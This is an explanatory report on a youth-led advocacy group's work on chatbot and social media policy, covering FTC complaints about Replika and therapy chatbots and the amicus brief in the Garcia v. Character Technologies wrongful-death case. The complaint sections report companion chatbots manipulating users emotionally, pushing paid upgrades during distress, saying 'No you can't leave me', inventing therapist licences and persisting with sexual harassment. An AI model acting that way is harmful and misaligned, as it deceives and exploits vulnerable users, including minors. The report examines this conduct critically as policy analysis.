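# The Young People's Alliance and its joint work with Encode, the Tech Justice Law Project and other youth and parent groups

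## The Young People's Alliance and its partner organizations

The Young People's Alliance (YPA) is a youth-led American nonprofit that lobbies for laws on social media and on AI companion chatbots, which are designed or marketed to act as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. Two teenagers started it in North Carolina, and it is now based in Washington, D.C. In its mission statement, which appears in Idealist's *Young People's Alliance* listing, YPA promises "bipartisan policy on the most important yet overlooked youth issues". It also campaigns on housing and registers student voters. On technology, it mostly works with other organizations, in four ways.

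An FTC complaint is a request for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, to investigate a company. It does not start a lawsuit, and the agency does not have to act on it. An amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief, goes to a judge from someone who is not a party to the case, and the judge can ignore it. A policy framework describes for lawmakers what a law should contain, and it has no force unless a legislature enacts something like it. One or a few organizations draft a sign-on letter and others sign it. The letter usually goes to lawmakers and puts the signers' support or opposition on record.

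None of these organizations can compel anyone to act. In March 2026 YPA signed a letter, published by the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026), that warned a House committee that a children's online safety bill would advance "over the objection of every group signed below". In June the House passed the bill, with newly negotiated text, by 267 votes to 117 (Bernard, 2026).

### Origins in North Carolina

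Accounts of YPA's founding differ by two years. According to UNC-Chapel Hill's alumni profile *Sam Hiner '25 advocates for young people* (2026), Sam Hiner and a childhood friend, Mick Tobin, founded it in May 2020, when Hiner was still in high school. *Young People's Alliance*, an entry in the conservative Capital Research Center's InfluenceWatch database, gives 2022. YPA received its federal tax exemption on July 1 of that year, which probably explains the gap. The entry also states that the two friends began looking for ways to oppose Republican initiatives in late 2016. This is harder to believe, since Hiner was 22 in January 2026 and would have been about 13 at the time.

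They began by emailing politicians. The pandemic made lobbying easier because meeting a legislator took only a Zoom link, according to *Sam Hiner*, a profile by Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, which named Hiner a "Young Defender". At first, YPA joined existing local efforts to end child marriage in North Carolina and to protect teenage drivers. When Hiner went to the University of North Carolina and Tobin to Duke, each campus got a chapter. By October 2023 there were nine chapters, all in North Carolina. In January 2026, UNC-Chapel Hill reported that YPA had 65 chapters and 1,800 members, or fewer than 30 members a chapter, with five full-time employees and more than 70 part-time workers. Hiner says he wants to make YPA "the AARP for young people", after the lobby for older Americans, but it is still far from that size.

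### House Bill 644

YPA's first piece of legislation was North Carolina's House Bill 644, the Social Media Algorithmic Control in Information Technology Act, which legislators filed in April 2023. Chapelboro's *College Student Group Leads NC Bill to Boost Privacy of Social Media* said Hiner's organization "put together" the bill. Hiner had emailed several lawmakers before one, Representative Jeff McNeely, agreed to help. After that, Hiner said, support began to "snowball", and groups working on child safety, education and eating disorders signed on.

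In *House Bill 644*, the legislature's staff attorney, McCraw (2023), explained that the bill would create a new unfair and deceptive trade practice for social media platforms with more than a million monthly US users. A platform could use a North Carolinian's data to recommend content only if that person consented, and it would have to provide the full service to people who refused. If the platform knew or had reason to know that a user was a minor, it could not use that user's data to choose posts or advertisements, even with consent, except to block harmful material.

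The bill deliberately kept age verification light. Users would simply state their age, and a platform was not liable if a minor lied. This avoided requiring identity documents, which makes such laws unpopular with privacy groups, but a 12-year-old who entered a false birth year would get only the adult protections. The attorney general could sue over violations. Individuals could also sue, under a private right of action, but only if a violation had caused harm. The bill also set up a 21-member data privacy task force and reserved one seat for a representative of YPA, whom the governor would appoint on the recommendation of YPA's head.

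The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, quickly objected to the bill in an April 25 letter to the committee. It said it shared the concern but that the bill "is not the solution", stressed the complexity of automated decision-making and called for more study (CCIA, 2023). According to Hiner, the companies said that any regulation would "break the algorithms".

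Hiner reported holding more than 100 meetings with state legislators, advocates and industry figures. The meetings won the bill 62 sponsors, more than half of the state House, but it did not get a floor vote. Open States' *Social Media Algorithmic Control in Information Technology Act* (2023) records that a committee approved a revised text on April 25, eight days after filing, and sent it to Appropriations, the last action it lists.

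After the bill died, a similar one passed the House unanimously in 2024 but never got out of the Senate, according to Privacy Daily's *NC Kids Privacy Bill Would Cover Biggest Social Platforms* (2025). In June 2025 McNeely was again a primary sponsor, this time of House Bill 860, which kept the million-user threshold, the opt-in rule, the protection for minors' data and the task force. It also added default settings for minors, such as turning off autoplay and notifications. Carolina Journal's *NC advances youth privacy bill targeting social media*, which does not mention YPA, reported that the bill cleared committee unanimously. Still, the students' draft very likely had some influence on the bill, given the same sponsor and so much of the same design.

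### The claim about the Kids Online Safety Act

By October 2023, YPA also said on its website that it had "got algorithmic provisions included in the Kids Online Safety Act" (KOSA). The federal bill would give platforms a legal duty to prevent certain harms to children. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but it then stalled in the House.

KOSA does have algorithm provisions. According to ModernAction's *Kids Online Safety Act*, the Senate bill requires platforms to tell users when personal data shapes what they see, and to let them switch, without charge or loss of service, to a feed based only on what they have directly provided, such as searches and subscriptions. These provisions somewhat resemble House Bill 644 but are weaker. The state bill required consent beforehand and ruled out such use of minors' data, whereas KOSA leaves the personalized feed on until someone turns it off. The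 encyclopedia article *Kids Online Safety Act* traces the provisions to a different bill, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which the Senate combined with KOSA in 2024. YPA may have had an earlier draft in mind, or may have lobbied for the combination, but so far the only evidence for its claim is its own statement.

There is better evidence for youth influence on another part of KOSA. In a September 2023 news article that Encode keeps on its website, an unnamed Senate Democratic aide said young advocates had played a key role in removing teenagers from a parental consent requirement, which then covered only children 12 and under. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the lead sponsor, said their mobilization "significantly changed my perspective". Most of the credit in the article goes to Design It For Us, one of YPA's partners.

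Other young people were lobbying against the same bill. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said it was working with hundreds of young activists who feared the bill would increase surveillance and restrict speech, particularly for queer and transgender users. Its organizer Sarah Philips objected to anyone treating young people's views as a "monolith". Hiner has since made a similar point, telling UNC-Chapel Hill that young people's opinions are not "defined by what youth activists think". These differences are a problem for any organization whose standing with lawmakers depends on speaking for a generation, and having 1,800 members doesn't resolve it.

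By the summer of 2026, the House and Senate had moved further apart on KOSA. The House had included its own version in the bill it passed in June. Broadband Breakfast reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, Blumenthal's Republican co-author, called that version "toothless" at a committee session on the Senate's text.

### What the partners bring

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which works on AI policy, as Encode Justice, and was an 18-year-old college student when the 2023 article appeared. By then Revanur had joined a roundtable on AI with Vice President Kamala Harris and had pressed officials at the White House science office about surveillance in schools while they drafted a voluntary AI "bill of rights". Alondra Nelson, who had led the drafting, said the group brought policy issues "to life" with examples such as facial recognition cameras in school hallways. Encode already knew the federal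 officials working on AI, while YPA's experience was in a state legislature and on social media feeds.

The Tech Justice Law Project supplies lawyers. Its director, Meetali Jain, helps represent Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her son's death. The youth groups are not parties to Garcia's case and addressed the court separately. The project also joined YPA and Encode in their FTC complaint about the companion chatbot Replika.

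Design It For Us is a coalition formed in 2022 to support California's Age Appropriate Design Code, a law on how online services must treat children and their data. Its strength is testimony, and its co-founder Emma Lembke testified before the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee in February 2023. In a letter to Vermont senators (Design It For Us, 2024), the coalition described a core team aged 18 to 26 and a network of "hundreds of youth activists and youth-led organizations". A federal judge blocked the California law in September 2023 as probably unconstitutional, which shows the limits of winning in a legislature. The coalition told the Vermont senators in its letter that drafters had rewritten their bill with the California litigation in mind.

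The youth groups overlap a good deal. InfluenceWatch lists both YPA and Encode Justice as supporting organizations of Design It For Us, and Revanur was a member of that coalition while running Encode. A letter signed by all three groups may therefore represent fewer than three separate constituencies.

They also share donors. In August 2023 the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund announced $2 million for youth groups, including YPA and Design It For Us. Grants ranged from $25,000 to $200,000; YPA's exact share is not public. Prince Harry and Meghan, whose Archewell Foundation is one of the fund's backers, called to congratulate Hiner. Another backer, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's Omidyar Network, also funded Encode directly, and YPA's website listed it as a partner.

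### The charge that wealthy donors run YPA

AFA Action, the political arm of the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group, has used this funding to attack YPA. In its October 2025 op-ed *The Young People's Alliance*, Aundrea Gomez pointed to the Youth Power Fund and its backers and asked whether YPA was truly "organic" or "a carefully crafted extension of wealthy progressive donors". Gomez also cited two YPA board members who had founded student groups in Georgia and Kentucky that emphasize diversity and LGBTQ initiatives, and argued that YPA's technology proposals would give the government access to vast amounts of personal data.

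Gomez states the facts about the fund correctly and could have cited others. YPA's early partners included Common Cause North Carolina and the New North Carolina Project, neither of which is conservative. InfluenceWatch reports that Design It For Us is legally a trade name of the North Fund, which the consultancy Arabella Advisors administers for left-of-center causes.

But the op-ed puts its main charge as a question and gives no evidence that a donor chose a YPA policy. The timing also weakens the charge, since YPA drafted House Bill 644 and found sponsors for it months before the fund announced its grants. That doesn't fully answer the charge, because Hiner has credited "grass-roots support and the financial backing" of an organization for getting a hearing at the legislature, so some money was probably there already. The size of the grant would also matter, since $200,000 could have reshaped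 a group with nine campus chapters, while $25,000 would hardly have paid for one employee.

The policy criticisms are weaker. House Bill 644 restricted what companies could do with personal data, and the documents it required them to send the state were their privacy policies and certificates of compliance. On housing, Gomez wrote that YPA would invite more government control and that a better solution was to "cut red tape". But YPA's link page features an article by Tobin that calls for allowing more small homes and speeding up approvals, which seems close to what Gomez recommended.

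YPA's allies on technology also include Republicans and conservative groups, which a progressive front would not pick. McNeely is a Republican. In April 2024 the Republican-led House Energy and Commerce Committee invited YPA's director of advocacy, Ava Smithing, to testify, and promoted her appearance in its *Witness Spotlight*. A month later the committee's chair retold Smithing's story to argue for a data privacy bill, in *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at Innovation, Data, and Commerce Subcommittee Markup*. When the Senate passed KOSA, the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *What They Are Saying* listed endorsements from Design It For Us alongside those from the Heritage Foundation, the American Principles Project and the Institute for Family Studies. Conservative family groups also backed YPA's 2025 framework on chatbots. YPA's funders and some of its campus work do lean left, but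 many conservatives want its technology agenda for reasons of their own.

### Leadership

Hiner still runs YPA. According to the January 2026 profile, Hiner is in charge of strategy, lobbies in Washington and is preparing a campaign called "Declaration for the American Dream", but plans to hand over eventually to "somebody new and young".

Smithing, who was director of advocacy when YPA made its 2025 filings on chatbots, has left the organization. Smithing (2026) testified to a Maryland Senate committee on March 11, 2026, as founding partner of The Attention Studio and "a former Director of Advocacy" at YPA. Smithing backed a state chatbot bill and attacked HR 7757, arguing that the federal bill would stop states from passing anything stronger. YPA's sign-on letter opposed HR 7757 the same month.

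## Complaints to regulators about Replika and therapy chatbots

At the start of 2025, Congress had passed no law on companion chatbots, and the prospects for one were poor. Even bills against deepfake pornography, which had wide support in both parties, had failed to pass both chambers the year before, as Chow noted in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (2025). But the federal ban on deceptive and unfair business practices already applied to chatbot companies. On January 28, 2025, YPA, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka, which makes Replika, under that ban. Replika dates from 2017 and offers its millions of users AI friends, girlfriends and boyfriends.

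The complaint came eight days after President Trump took office. He had made Andrew Ferguson chair of the FTC. Ferguson had mostly argued for deregulation as a commissioner, while the previous chair, Lina Khan, had pursued technology companies aggressively. Hiner told Chow that the complaint could still gain support because both parties wanted to regulate social media harms and the Senate had passed KOSA.

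### The legal tests

Encode cited 15 U.S.C. § 45, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and 16 CFR § 2.2, the rule on asking the FTC to act. Unfairness and deception are separate tests, and a company can break the law by failing either one.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. When an advertiser targets a particular group, such as teenagers or people in distress, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the ad. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was harmed.

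Unfairness is harder to prove. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. The injury is usually to money or health. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says emotional harm will not ordinarily be enough, which is a serious obstacle for a complaint about emotional dependence.

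A request to the FTC under 16 CFR § 2.2 needs no special form. Anyone can send a signed statement that names the company and describes the alleged violation, along with any evidence they have. The sender does not become a party to any resulting case and cannot collect damages through it. Advocacy groups file these requests because they lack the FTC's power to demand internal documents.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, a 2024 paper on encrypted messaging, calls American consumer protection law "a broad hammer" and notes that it gives companies no precise technical specification to meet. The law can therefore be used against products that no legislator had in mind, but it gives chatbot companies little guidance about which designs are illegal.

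### Replika's advertising

*TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, the Tech Justice Law Project's own summary, begins with the charges about advertising. The groups alleged that Luka promised vulnerable people therapeutic and emotional benefits with no clinical validation. They also alleged that it made unsupported claims about teaching languages and coaching users on their finances, misstated scientific research, and ran testimonials from nonexistent users.

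The health claims fit the deception test well. If an ad promised that Replika would relieve anxiety, a dated screenshot would be enough to prove that Luka made the claim. Whether the claim misleads depends on what evidence Luka had when it ran the ad, because the FTC reads a health claim as implying that the advertiser has competent and reliable scientific support. For most health benefits, the FTC expects randomized controlled trials, so it would demand Luka's studies. If Luka had only surveys of satisfied users, the ad would probably be deceptive even if Replika does comfort people. Materiality needs almost no proof, since the FTC presumes that health claims matter to buyers.

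Luka's best defense would be that some of its wording, such as "a friend who is always there", is too vague to test. That defense would not cover "reduces anxiety", which can be tested. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, said Replika promises to "cure their loneliness and treat their mental illness", but this is his summary, and the FTC would have to judge the ads themselves.

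The charge about misreported studies requires less investigation because anyone can compare an ad with the paper it cites. If the paper reports only a correlation and the ad claims a cure, that comparison provides most of the evidence for the charge.

The most clear-cut charge is that Luka used fake testimonials. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, some ads displayed real people's information, such as social media handles, to make invented endorsements look genuine. The FTC could ask the owners of those handles whether they wrote the endorsements, and ask Luka who did. A federal rule that took effect in October 2024 bans testimonials from people who do not exist and lets the FTC seek civil penalties for knowing violations, so this is probably the easiest charge to win for ads that ran after that date.

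### Payment prompts and emotional pressure

The groups also objected to how Replika sells subscriptions. According to Chow, they alleged that its bots send users blurred "romantic" images that bring up a pop-up for the premium version when clicked. The bots also allegedly send messages about upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation.

Some independent reports support this. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) says Replika sent a researcher, Boine, blurred explicit images and then encouragement to subscribe. When Boine moved to delete the app, its replies included "No you can't leave me." Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, also warns that some users report feeling guilted into longer conversations. These individual reports cannot show how often this happens or whether Luka planned it.

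Alex, an anonymous Replika user who read the 67-page complaint, thought that the groups had overreached on the images. Alex wrote in *Replika Controversy 2026* that blurred previews are normal in free apps, but that a payment prompt in the middle of an emotional conversation is "genuinely harmful". The unfairness test supports the same distinction. Small payments by many people can add up to substantial injury, but most users can close a pop-up, so the injury looks avoidable. The groups therefore have to argue that someone who is upset and attached to a bot is much less able to refuse the prompt.

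To prove that, the FTC would need to know what triggers the prompts. If Luka's code sends them at random, some will appear at emotional moments by chance. If Luka tested different timings and kept the one that sold the most subscriptions to distressed users, the case is far stronger. Only the company's records could show which happened. The FTC's *NGL Complaint*, against the makers of an anonymous messaging app, cited this kind of evidence, including text messages in which a co-founder discussed the alleged violations with employees.

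The most ambitious allegation is that Replika's human-like design is itself deceptive. Replika bots have invented backstories and keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and feelings, and the company boasts in its ads that users forget they are talking to an AI. But users know they downloaded a chatbot. The FTC would have to stretch its deception test considerably to find that a design can mislead people emotionally even when they know the bot is not a person.

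### Teenagers and the adults-only rule

Replika is officially for adults, but Hiner said many teenagers get around its safeguards. The Tech Justice Law Project said several of the ads were aimed at teenagers. Neither said how many underage users Replika has.

The app's safeguard is to ask users their age. When reviewers for Protect Young Eyes' *APP Review* chose "younger than 18" on an iPhone, the app locked them out, and deleting and reinstalling it did not help. This stops only teenagers who answer honestly the first time. YPA is in a slightly odd position here, since House Bill 644 would also have relied on users to state their own age. The ads are therefore better evidence than the age question, because a company that advertises to teenagers should expect them to sign up.

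### Research on Replika's users

Chow's article lists several studies behind the charge that users become dependent. In a 2023 study, researchers found that Replika bots tried to speed up relationships by "giving presents" and starting conversations about confessing love, and that users grew attached in as little as two weeks. Other researchers described users as "deeply connected or addicted" and linked the apps to more social anxiety offline. That link could run in either direction, because anxious people may be more likely to choose a chatbot.

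The reports of bots encouraging suicide, eating disorders, self-harm or violence come from a study in *New Media & Society* by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, who analyzed 582 posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum from 2017 to 2021. They found a form of dependence in which users felt that Replika had its own needs and that they had to look after it. Forum posts can show that such harms occur but not how common they are, and these posts are about much older versions of the software.

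*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a larger study released three months after the complaint, searched more than 150,000 Google Play reviews of Replika and found about 800, or roughly 0.5%, that reported sexual harassment by the chatbot. In about 22% of those cases, the bot persisted after the user objected. The share of reviews can't be read as a rate among users, since most people never write a review and unhappy users may be more likely to. The study also connected the harassment to Luka's sexualized advertising, which supports the groups' argument that the harassment comes from the product's design.

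Some users seem to benefit from Replika. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used the app and reported in 2024 that 30 of them, or 3%, credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The finding relies on users' own accounts, and the study did not randomly assign anyone to use the app. Benefits like these would count in Luka's favor under the unfairness test, but they would not excuse a fake testimonial.

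### Luka's reply

Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. In October 2024, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had responded to earlier critics by telling the *Washington Post* that "you just can't account for every single possible thing that people say in chat" and that the technology had improved greatly. Her first point is fair for strange or harmful messages, but it doesn't apply to advertisements or payment screens, which a company writes and approves.

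Alex reports that in February 2026 Kuyda argued for industry standards rather than legislation on AI therapy apps, and cited a study as evidence that Replika reduces loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Alex also found no public response from Luka to the charge about testimonials.

### The June 2025 complaint about therapy chatbots

Less than five months later, YPA and the Tech Justice Law Project joined a second, much broader complaint against Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, which both let users create chatbot characters for other people to talk to. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, led the complaint, and 22 organizations signed it, including a teachers' union, a health workers' union and disability groups. Encode and Design It For Us did not sign.

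The coalition gathered most of its evidence by using the products. The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) reports that testers who searched for "licensed therapist" found dozens of characters. The most popular, on Character.AI, had 46 million interactions. A therapy character on Meta's service claimed licenses in 36 jurisdictions and gave a "secure link" for checking them, but the linked page did not exist. Characters on both services promised confidentiality, although both companies' policies allowed the companies to use chats for purposes such as marketing and product development.

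In its best test, the coalition built its own character on Character.AI, called it "Trauma therapist" and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. The character told a tester that it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a license number, but the state's lookup tool showed nobody with that number. Under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post, Character.AI could argue that the user who created a character was responsible for its false claims. But in this test the creator had written that the character was unlicensed, so the false claim must have come from the company's model.

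Character.AI displayed a warning that its therapist was "not a real person or licensed professional", but the coalition found that it was in small type and disappeared after the first messages. Many users presumably understood that they were role-playing, so 46 million interactions does not mean that 46 million people were deceived. But the legal test is whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable person, and a disclaimer does little good if the chatbot later contradicts it.

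The background section is less careful than the tests. It appears to count one teenager's death twice, and it cites a lawsuit under the case number 2024-CV-12345, which looks like a placeholder. An agency could still use the transcripts without relying on the background section.

The coalition sent the complaint to the FTC and to the attorneys general and therapist licensing boards of every state and Washington, D.C. This had two advantages over the Replika complaint. State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer protection laws when the FTC does not act. Licensing boards enforce laws against practicing a profession without a license, and may not need to prove any injury. Pennsylvania's medical practice law, for example, lets a court stop unlicensed practice without evidence that it harmed a particular person. But addressing so many offices made the legal argument more generic. The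 coalition listed possible violations and left each office to work out which of its own laws applied.

### The FTC's response

Ferguson had already shown some skepticism about part of the Replika complaint. In a September 2024 dissent about targeted advertising, he wrote that "lawmakers and regulators should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". That view is a large obstacle to a case about emotional dependence, though not to one about invented testimonials or unproven health claims.

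On September 10, 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Luka. The FTC (2025) asked in its cover letter how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm, approve characters and advertise their products. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) set a 45-day deadline. The FTC conducted the inquiry as a study, under a power it uses for research without "a specific law enforcement purpose". The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) called the inquiry "a welcome step".

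The FTC's questions overlap with both complaints, and both targets of the June complaint received orders. But the inquiry had many other possible causes. Families had sued Character.AI. Texas had opened investigations into Character.AI and Meta, and 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about harm to children, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The January complaint is also unlikely to have been the main trigger, because Luka received no order. Ferguson presented the inquiry as a way to protect children, which may be why the FTC left out Replika, an app officially for adults.

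By December 2026 the FTC had announced no enforcement action on either complaint. Its investigations are usually confidential, so there could be one the public doesn't know about. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* concluded that the agency had "largely ceased" acting against AI companies over what their products can do. The agency had also set aside its settlement with Rytr, an AI writing assistant it had accused of generating fake reviews.

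Still, Ferguson's FTC has pursued sales tactics similar to those alleged against Replika. Its complaint against the maker of Sendit, a messaging app popular with teenagers, alleges that a company leader knew users had complained about fake messages and unfair purchases. In October 2026 the agency also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, though this appears to be a separate matter. The groups might have done better with a shorter complaint about Replika's ads and payment prompts.

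### Action in Italy and the states

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in May 2025, partly because its age checks were inadequate. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) groups this fine with the Replika complaint and several court settlements as "establishing concrete legal liability", but the complaint has gone unanswered and so establishes no liability. There is also no sign that the complaint influenced Italy, which had already temporarily banned Replika in 2023.

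In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, becoming the first state to sue an AI chatbot company, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. On May 1 Pennsylvania sued the company to stop what it called the unlawful practice of medicine, in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). Pennsylvania's suit was very close to what the June 2025 coalition had asked for. The coalition may have helped give officials the idea, but journalists had reported on chatbots with false credentials before the coalition filed.

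Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and for users' data in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the states' broader investigation to a 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit and does not credit the coalition, though it mentions characters that present themselves as therapists and doctors.

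The bankruptcy has made the coalition's warning about confidentiality more concrete. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that by late November a bidder had offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories, and that the deal depended on transferring those records without asking users again.

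## The youth groups' brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies

YPA submitted a brief about Character.AI to a federal judge about two months before it joined the complaint about therapy chatbots. Megan Garcia had filed the lawsuit in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. It was the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*.

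Setzer had started using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, some of which sent him romantic and sexual messages. Garcia alleged that he became addicted to the app and that a character urged him to "come home" moments before his death. She sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Her main claims were that the app was defectively designed, that the defendants failed to warn of its dangers, and that they deceived users into thinking its characters were real people.

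The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented Garcia. YPA and Encode had already worked with the Tech Justice Law Project, filing the Replika complaint jointly with it in January 2025. YPA, Encode and Design It For Us were not parties to Garcia's case, so they could not question witnesses, appeal or influence a settlement. They filed an amicus brief on March 31, 2025, and announced it the next day. Five student attorneys at a University of Colorado technology law clinic drafted the brief under the clinic's director, Vivek Krishnamurthy.

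### The free speech defense

In January 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. When deciding a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. If not, the case ends before discovery, when each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. An early dismissal would therefore have kept the company's internal records private.

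The company mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Clay Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, thought "a mountain of case-law precedent" supported this argument. Courts had repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed media companies for a suicide or a killing, unless the speech fell into an unprotected category such as incitement or obscenity. One failed suit blamed a video game for a stabbing, and another blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* for a suicide. "The medium makes no difference," the company argued, as quoted by Courthouse News. Courts have good reason to dismiss such cases early, because publishers would avoid dark or difficult subjects if any bereaved family could put them through years of litigation.

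The company also relied on listeners' rights. The First Amendment protects people who receive speech as well as those who speak, so users might have a right to receive a chatbot's words even if the chatbot has no rights and nobody at the company chose those words. Calvert pointed out that this argument would let a court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking. Garcia also wanted a court order changing how the characters behave, which would affect every user.

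This argument is strong outside Garcia's case. The digital rights group EFF warned that if chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in their own brief that output can reflect the expressive choices of both developers and users.

Garcia's lawyers replied that listeners' rights require a human speaker, and that nobody in the case claimed the chatbot's words as their own. They compared the chatbot to a parrot, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

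### What the youth groups argued

The groups asked the judge to let the case go ahead without settling the constitutional question. Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression Supporting Mother* (2025) summarizes their reasoning. No US court had held that everything a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind these chatbots, produces is protected speech, and First Amendment scholars acknowledged that the question was open. A dismissal could have created that rule before anyone had examined the technology.

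They then argued that the answer depends on facts. Their main authority was *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett called for a "fact-intensive" analysis and expected it to differ between platforms and between the functions of a single platform. The groups said the court needed to know how Character.AI works, who controls it, how people perceive it and what harm it causes, especially to a minor. The company held most of that information, so the court would need discovery to get it. The groups added that other judges had declined to dismiss cases about new technologies, including suits over social media design, at such an early stage.

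Barrett's opinion gives this argument only moderate support. A single justice's concurrence does not bind any court, and Barrett was writing about software that sorts posts written by humans, while Character.AI's model writes the text itself. The defendants also had a reasonable answer, that most of these facts are irrelevant if users have a right to receive the text no matter how it was produced. To rebut this, the groups had to show that the origin of the words matters.

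The brief did try to show this, though the groups' announcement barely mentions it. Grigic, one of the student attorneys, writes in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* that the brief argued LLM output should not count as speech because it lacks human intent and expressive purpose. The brief pointed out that copyright law already denies protection to works that no human created. It also warned that treating output as speech would stop courts and legislatures from dealing with harms specific to LLMs. Law360 covered this broader argument in *Free Speech Protections Cover Humans, Not AI, Amici Tell Judge* (2025).

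The copyright comparison is weak. Copyright determines who owns a text, while the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict it and protects writing that nobody owns, such as Shakespeare's plays. The argument about intent is better but fits awkwardly with the rest of the campaign. YPA's Ava Smithing said in the announcement that the dispute was "man vs those controlling the machines". The more closely a company controls how its characters talk, the easier it is to see their words as the company's own expression. The groups could answer that designing a character to keep people chatting is a commercial choice that expresses no message, but a court would need evidence about the design to decide that.

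This is probably why the groups made such a narrow request. The judge could let the case continue without accepting their view of speech, because real doubt about the law was a reason to wait. A ruling that LLM output is never speech would have been an obvious target on appeal and alarmed groups like EFF. Garcia's lawyers were already arguing that the output was not speech, so the youth groups could add more by giving the judge a cautious way to reach the same result. The announcement does not discuss strategy, so these motives are inferences.

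### The May 2025 ruling

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida heard arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* on April 28 and let most of the case proceed in an order filed on May 21, 2025.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that its users were receiving speech, and Conway found that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". It had compared its characters to video game characters and to people on social media without explaining how they were alike in relevant ways.

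Conway reasoned that speech must be expressive, and found a different passage of Barrett's opinion "instructive". Barrett had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners hand content moderation to an AI. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that situation, and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". The heading of that part of the order adds "at this stage".

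Conway left the company free to raise its First Amendment defense again with better arguments or evidence. People on both sides have attributed broader holdings to her that she did not make. Tech Justice Law says she concluded that chatbot outputs lack the human intent needed for speech. The trade group NetChoice, which opposed the decision, described it as a ruling that AI outputs "are not protected by the First Amendment".

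It is hard to tell whether the youth groups influenced Conway. The order lists their brief on its first page but never discusses it. She did what they asked, and she cited an earlier decision that declined to dismiss a claim "in its infancy" without binding authority. But the company had also relied on *Moody*, so she would have read the case anyway, and she did not quote the lines on fact-intensive analysis that the groups had emphasized. The brief may have made caution seem more respectable, but the order contains no direct evidence of this.

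Other parts of the ruling may be more useful to families. Conway treated Character.AI as a product, so people can sue over defects in the app's design, but not over the "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and the characters' human mannerisms. Suing over design lets plaintiffs avoid much of the dispute about speech, though the line between design and expression is blurry because a chatbot expresses its human mannerisms in words.

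Conway also let the deception claim proceed because Garcia had alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Setzer believed them. Google remained a defendant because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it supplied a component of the app and knowingly helped Character Technologies. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer, not his mother.

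### The attempted appeal and discovery

Critics attacked the First Amendment section almost immediately. The free speech group FIRE called the analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found it odd that the defendants could invoke listeners' rights without claiming to be the publishers of the speech. This does expose a gap in the order, because Conway said little about why listeners, if they have rights of their own, would lose them when no human chose the words.

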